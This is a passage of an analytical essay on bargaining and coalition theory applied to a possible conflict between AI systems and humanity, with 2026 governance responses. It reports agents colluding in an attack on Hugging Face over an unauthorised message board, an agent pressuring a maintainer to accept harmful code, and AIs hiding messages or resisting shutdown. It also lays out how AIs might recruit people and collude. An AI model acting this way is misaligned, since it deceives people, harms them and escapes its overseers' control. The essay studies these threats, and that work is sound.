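Goldstein approaches this question through the bargaining model of war, which the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995. Two parties, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability p, and the war destroys a fraction d of the prize. A can then expect p(1 − d) from fighting, and B can expect (1 − p)(1 − d). Both prefer peace to war if A's share, x, satisfies

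p(1 − d) ≤ x ≤ p(1 − d) + d

If two sides have even chances in a war that would destroy a fifth of the prize, each can expect 0.4 of the prize from fighting, so any division that gives one side between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both. Since war always destroys something, such a division exists whenever the two sides agree about the odds.

Problems arise when each side's odds of winning a war change over time. Suppose that people and an AI divide 100 units now and another 100 later. The AI would win a war 10% of the time now and 90% of the time later. A war destroys a tenth of everything, and whoever wins the first war keeps what is left of both sets of units.

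If people fight now, they can expect 0.9 × 0.9 × 200 = 162 units, and the AI can expect 18. Both would do better with a deal that gave people 170 and the AI 30. But people would have to receive at least 70 of their units later, when the AI could expect 81 from a war and so wouldn't settle for 30. People could then keep at most 19. Even if the AI gave them all 100 units now, they would end up with at most 119, so they would do better to attack now. The AI may be sincere when it offers the deal, but nothing will hold it to the terms once it is stronger. Goldstein calls this a commitment problem and argues that it would make war between AI and humanity more likely.

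Some agreements would make the problem worse because they would change the balance of power. Goldstein's examples are an AI's right to improve itself and a switch that people could use to turn it off. Any compromise on either would make one side stronger and the other weaker. An AI's human partners would face the same difficulty. The help it would most want from them, such as more computers or protection from being shut down, would also let it stop needing them sooner.

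The problem is less severe under some conditions. According to the political scientist Jack Levy, whom Goldstein quotes, a declining power has much less reason to attack early if its rival's growth is limited. A rising power may also leave the terms alone if it is content with them, for instance because it gains from trade. Fearon argued that if the balance shifts gradually, the parties may be able to keep adjusting the bargain and avoid war.

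Goldstein expects AI to shift the balance quickly, partly because some abilities have appeared suddenly as developers trained larger models. Other researchers attribute many of those jumps to the way the tests were scored. But Goldstein also points out that AI systems may increasingly improve other AI systems, which could cause a fast shift even if no single ability appeared suddenly. A fast shift would leave people less time to find allies of their own.

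Goldstein treats humanity as one party, but his conclusion changes if humanity is several parties. The people in the example attack early because they expect to lose later. If they were rival states, each might leave the attack to the others, or might keep using the AI because it feared a neighbour more than the AI. So the commitment problem could unite people against an AI, or it could only make the AI's human partners nervous.

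People the AI tries to recruit need to worry about a broken promise only if their reward comes later. An AI can't credibly promise an official a province after its victory, but it can pay money into the official's account today. It would therefore have to buy most of its help in advance, when it had the least to pay with. A partner could also protect themselves by keeping control of something the AI needed, such as the building that housed its computers, but only until the AI had copies of itself elsewhere.

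People dealing with an AI have had more warning than Tlaxcala had about the Spaniards, since AI developers say openly that they expect their systems to become much more capable. But a partner would find it hard to judge how soon that will happen. Goldstein notes that nobody knows how to estimate an AI's chance of military victory from its test scores, and that each side may have reason to bluff about its strength.

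### Partners who know they are dealing with a machine

In 2019 Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues tested whether people cooperate with a machine when they know what it is. They had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with either a person or a bot, and told some players the truth about their partner while deceiving others. The bots were better than people at getting their partners to cooperate, but this advantage disappeared when players believed they were facing a bot. Players stayed biased against bots even after many rounds in which the bot had cooperated.

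Distrust may not be the whole explanation. In nine experiments reported in 2021, Karpus and colleagues had people play classic games of cooperation and trust with either another person or an AI. Players expected the AI to cooperate about as much as a person would, but they returned its cooperation less often and were more willing to exploit it. Players in the later Cicero games similarly lied to the program more than to one another.

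These results suggest that the commitment problem applies to people as well as to the AI. People may take an AI's help and then drop it, because they feel little obligation to a machine. An AI that expected this would have a reason to pass as human, or to choose partners who couldn't easily do without it. However, these were all games for small stakes with unfamiliar machines, and many people have since talked to chatbots every day for years, which may have changed their habits of trust.

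### What an AI can talk people into

People may treat an argument differently from a promise, because they can weigh an argument without trusting whoever makes it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of AI and human persuaders. The researchers, several of them from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), ran four experiments in which persuaders tried to convince 6,923 people over 18,978 conversations.

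In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with a person or an AI who tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. The researchers measured every effect against a control group that chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders could win up to £1,000.

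| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinions | Further points by which AI beat them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best of 1,154 workers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after eight hours of coaching with the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

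Among people who at first opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments clearly beat the AI's average.

Most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at the debaters' length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. Persuaders who made more factual claims moved opinions more, whether or not the claims were true. Participants were also very poor at noticing a partner's false claims. An AI recruiting people by text would therefore lose little persuasiveness by inventing facts, at least until somebody checked them.

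The fourth experiment measured behavior. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and Claude increased it by about 21 pence.

The effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among those who answered the political questions, typically ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. A single conversation is thus a weak way to win a lasting ally. An AI could talk to the same person every day, but the study didn't test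 whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

It also leaves open whether an AI could recruit people against other people. Participants didn't learn whether their partner was an AI or what it might gain, and giving 21 pence to a children's charity is a much smaller step than betraying an employer. Hackenburg and colleagues cite one study in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. That is some evidence that people would listen to arguments from a known AI, but not that they would rely on its promises. The persuaders and participants were also strangers, and an AI might find it much harder to be more persuasive than someone's friends or colleagues.

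Finally, these are average effects, but someone looking for an accomplice needs only the rare person who will agree. We can't tell from the study's numbers how many such people there are.

### Attachment to a retired chatbot

Some people already feel loyal to a particular AI. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested under the slogan "Keep4o", and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 social media posts from the campaign and found that people protested mainly because they had built their work around the model or had come to treat it as a companion. Lai also found that users' anger at having no choice helped turn private complaints into a collective protest about rights.

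OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, despite further protests. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that share came to hundreds of thousands of people.

The campaign shows that an AI can gain human defenders who act together and sometimes get their way. But these defenders sacrificed little, and they were asking a company to keep selling a product. Nobody has shown that the model organised the protest, and the users weren't choosing it over other people's safety. They were also attached to one model, so they might not feel the same loyalty to a different AI. An AI that tried to win such loyalty might gain much more of it, but there is no good evidence yet either way.

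### When the person says no

In August 2026, AISI's *Incident Report* described how an AI agent under test pressured the maintainer of a public software project to accept harmful code, and the maintainer refused. AISI cautions that it saw only a few such events, under unusual conditions, and can't be certain whether the agent knew it was dealing with a real person. One refusal also doesn't show how many other maintainers would have agreed.

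Refusals matter more to an AI if the people who refuse also warn others. Suppose one person in 10,000 would agree to help and one in 1,000 would report the approach to somebody who acted on it. An AI that approached people one after another would have only a 9% chance of finding a helper before the first report, however many people it could contact. If its approaches looked so innocent that only one in 100,000 reported them, the chance would be 91%. An AI recruiting in secret would therefore gain less from reaching more people than from making its requests look ordinary.

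## Would the AI side be one player, and would people stay divided?

Most of the comparisons so far treat the AI as a single player facing many people with conflicting interests. But several companies build AI systems, and those systems' goals may conflict with one another as well as with people's. If AIs were rivals, people might make separate deals with some of them, as the East India Company did with members of the coalition against it. Each AI that changed sides would both weaken the AI side and strengthen the human side.

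### Why rival AIs might still combine

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* imagines several AIs that are more capable than people and have conflicting goals. People try to control them by rewarding any AI that informs on the others. The essay lists the usual reasons to expect this to fail. Very good reasoners may think so much alike that each can predict the others and keep to a deal that none of them proposed. They might jointly build a successor that pursues a weighted mix of their goals, and give it everything they control. They could also hide messages for one another in ordinary text.

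The author finds these reasons plausible but thinks a simpler one is enough. Strong parties talk to one another far more often than they talk to weak ones, so they can keep improving their deals while the weak party waits for its next meeting. In the essay's example, a tribe is caught between two industrial nations that hate each other, and a clever member of the tribe offers to help each nation against the other. But the nations meet constantly, each learns what the tribe has offered its rival, and each can make the other a better offer than the tribe can. They end up dividing the territory.

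Real colonial powers were not always so cooperative. Britain and France fought each other in India, and French help gave Mysore a much better chance against the Company. But AIs could negotiate much faster than eighteenth-century governments, which strengthens the essay's argument.

AIs also don't need similar goals to gain from a joint takeover. Suppose two AIs each want the whole world for their own project, and each values getting it at 1 and being shut down at 0. If neither cares what happens to the world when it loses, a joint takeover followed by a coin toss is worth 0.5 to each, so both prefer it to being shut down. The coin toss is worth 0 only if each values the other's success at −1. Two AIs with unrelated goals are therefore not opponents in the way that chess players are. People could try to train AIs with exactly opposite goals, but that would require much finer control over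 an AI's goals than developers have.

### Making a plot hard to join

The engineer Eric Drexler thinks people can set up AI systems so that collusion is a losing strategy even for a selfish and very capable AI, an argument he restates in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. Collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that can talk freely, deal with one another repeatedly and succeed without everybody's help. Drexler would instead use many different systems, let them communicate only through a few narrow channels, and have some look for faults in the answers that others propose. A system that keeps no memory of earlier problems also can't build up trust with a partner.

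A numerical example shows why numbers can help. Suppose a plot succeeds 60% of the time if no member reports it and always fails if one does. The plotters would divide the world equally, and each thinks that any other member will stay silent with a probability of 95%. An AI then gains by reporting the plot if people offer it more than joining is worth:

| AIs in the plot | Value of joining, if they decide independently | Value of joining, if the others all decide alike |
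|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28.5% of the world | 28.5% |
| 5 | 9.8% | 11.4% |
| 20 | 1.1% | 2.9% |

With two AIs, people would have to offer an informer more than a quarter of the world. With twenty AIs that decide independently, just over 1% would be enough, although people would have to give up about 23% in total if all twenty came forward. The AIs would also have to believe that people would keep their promise, which may be hard if people have a record of taking a machine's help and giving nothing back.

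The reward needed to get an AI to report a plot falls this quickly only if a single report stops the plot. If the plot can succeed without some of the AIs, adding more AIs gives the plotters more possible recruits. Rulers who fear a coup often keep their inner circle small for this reason.

Critics of Drexler reply that if twenty systems are much cleverer than people and would all gain by cooperating, they will probably find a way to do it that nobody thought of. But Drexler claims only that some arrangements would prevent collusion, and examples of arrangements that fail don't refute this. Somebody would still have to build such an arrangement and keep to it while less careful developers built something more capable. Drexler's answer is to use systems with limited tasks early on to design defences and look for weaknesses in them, so that a later AI has less to gain by attacking.

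An incident in July 2026 offers some evidence about how AIs behave when they can talk to each other. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At least one agent stayed out because it judged the plan malicious. The abstainers didn't stop the attack, so partial collusion was enough. The agents had also been talking on a message board that nobody had authorised, which is a bad sign for any plan that depends on limiting AIs to narrow communication channels. But one model accounted for most of the activity and a second for only about 5%, according to Greenblatt's summary. The incident therefore shows that copies of one AI may not all act together, but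 it is little evidence of whether AIs from competing companies would.

### Finding allies among the AIs

If AIs did split into camps, people might join one of them. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that many powerful AIs would probably be safer for humanity than one. Suppose each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing human values. If a single AI defeats all its rivals, people have a 10% chance of a good outcome. If a large number survive, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side, and people could also have some influence by joining a coalition, as small states do.

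If each of twenty AIs independently had a 10% chance of sharing human values, the chance that at least one did would be 88%. But if developers train all their systems in similar ways, the systems may all share human values or all lack them, and the chance would then be close to 10%. One friendly AI also may not be enough, because a small bloc has no power if everyone else combines.

An AI that doesn't share human values might still want people as allies against a stronger AI. Suppose the strongest AI has a strength of 10, a second AI has 7 and people have 5. As in the model of the junta, the second AI could help people remove the strongest and would then be stronger than they are. People would be safe with it afterwards only if it cared about them, if something could hold it to its promise, or if they had gained enough strength from the victory to match it.

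A commenter on the essay about the tribe expects AIs that partly share human values to gather around humanity, much as the Allies of the Second World War gathered around democracy, while other AIs form an alliance of convenience. But the Allies relied heavily on the Soviet Union, which was not a democracy, and their alliance broke up soon after it won. So the example is better evidence that people could find partners than that shared values would keep those partners loyal.

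Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that a world with many AIs has its own dangers, since people could die as bystanders if the AIs fought long wars. They still think many AIs are the better bet, but say this depends on how likely such wars are.

Several AIs may also never get the chance to coexist, since the first would have a reason to disable the second before it could resist. In their simplest model, the first AI succeeds if

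time to attack < second AI's delay in arriving + time to defend

If the second AI arrives 60 days after the first and an attack takes 6 days, only the first survives. If the second arrives after 15 days and needs 3 days to defend itself, while an attack takes 30, both survive. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively argue that an attack will take less time than either preparing a defence or the gap between the two arrivals. In cybersecurity, an attacker needs to find only one weakness, and a defender with few resources is unlikely to find and repair the same one. So the outcome they think is safer for people, in which both AIs survive, may well be less likely. They note that their model leaves out people, who might detect the first AI and disable it.

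### Would a common threat unite people?

Holden Karnofsky, who later joined the AI company Anthropic, doesn't think a balance of power among AIs would help if they were willing to cooperate with each other. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, he argues that AIs no cleverer than people could win by numbers. He supposes that training the first AI able to do any job a person can do from a computer takes 10^30 calculations, and that running one copy takes 10^14 a second. The computing power used for training could then run about 300 million copies for a year. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population, and the copies could earn money to rent more computers.

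Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that the AIs coordinate against people, so his calculation shows what a united AI side could do. A reader can accept the whole calculation and still doubt that AIs would unite.

He expects some warning signs before a takeover but doubts that people would stop it in time. He compares a takeover to a revolution, in which people mostly avoid isolated, hopeless attacks and start fighting quickly once they see a chance to win together. AIs might likewise behave well until the last moment. They might also run a headquarters on property that human allies had bought for them. Governments could know that these AIs wanted independence without knowing how great a threat they posed, and might hesitate to attack them, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

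The comparison also works in the other direction, since people can start fighting just as quickly. A takeover would also harm almost everyone, whereas revolutions usually have many supporters. The outcome then depends on whether governments see a takeover as a greater danger than one another.

Suppose two states compete to build the most capable AI, and winning is worth 10 to each. They are equally likely to win if both race or both go slowly, but a state that races alone always wins. The risk of an AI takeover is 2% if both go slowly, 10% if one races and 18% if both do. Both states are better off if both go slowly than if both race. But each does better by racing, whatever the other does, unless it thinks a takeover would be a loss of more than about 51, or five times what winning is worth. A state that believes this will go slowly even if its rival races.

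In this example, the two sides don't need to trust each other if both consider the threat grave enough. Otherwise they face a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement to slow down needs enforcement. So a warning sign could help a great deal by convincing governments that the threat is grave, even if it didn't make them trust each other.

### What governments and companies agreed to in 2026

An investigator of the attack on Hugging Face called it a major warning shot, and perhaps the last, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. The months that followed are a small test of how people respond.

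In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing that AI companies admit outside evaluators, coordinate the pace of progress and seek cooperation between countries. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that companies should slow the pace. But the two companies committed only to the evaluators, which each can accept without waiting for anyone else. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need to slow down. Later that month, the three companies joined Google, Nvidia and xAI in signing a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

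The United States and China went further toward cooperation on AI than many people expected, at least in words. In September they announced talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

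Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI stays under human control (Chinese state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. Trump also announced "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes this as a new position for Trump, who had insisted that regulation would help China. It adds that nobody had announced what the guardrails would be, when they would come or how they would apply.

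Meanwhile, the two governments kept competing. Three days before the summit, the United States announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Exporters now need a licence to ship these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though companies with American headquarters are exempt. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the rule took effect the day the leaders met, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

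Bessent saw no conflict between the agreement on military decisions and the AI race, in which he said the United States must stay ahead. Trump said he would accept reasonable regulation, but not if it destroyed "trillions of dollars of value", and told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). SI, for super intelligence, is his administration's name for AI. A leader who values winning this highly would slow down alone only if the threat were very grave.

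These steps differ greatly in how much each country gives up. Talks require little. A promise to keep people involved in military decisions could be a disadvantage in a war, when leaving them out might be faster, but a country gives up little by making the promise if the other side can't check it. The chip rule loses American companies sales, but one government imposed it on the other. Nothing announced in Shenzhen came close to the troops that the allies against Napoleon pledged. A comparable step might be for both countries to limit the computing power used to train their largest models and let each other's inspectors count the chips.

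The incident channel may be worth more than its low cost suggests. A warning sign can unite two governments only if both learn of it and believe it. Without the channel, each might dismiss the other's alarm as a trick to slow it down. But the first government to use the channel will have to admit a failure to its main rival, so it will be tempted to stay silent.

American voters have been more united on a narrower issue, with voters from both parties opposing the unlimited growth of data centres in the November midterm elections. Communities near data centres complain mainly about noise and pollution. KJZZ reports that Trump advised these communities to make the companies pay rather than turn them away. If each community follows this advice separately, it will bargain much as the three towns did when the outsider came to buy the river.
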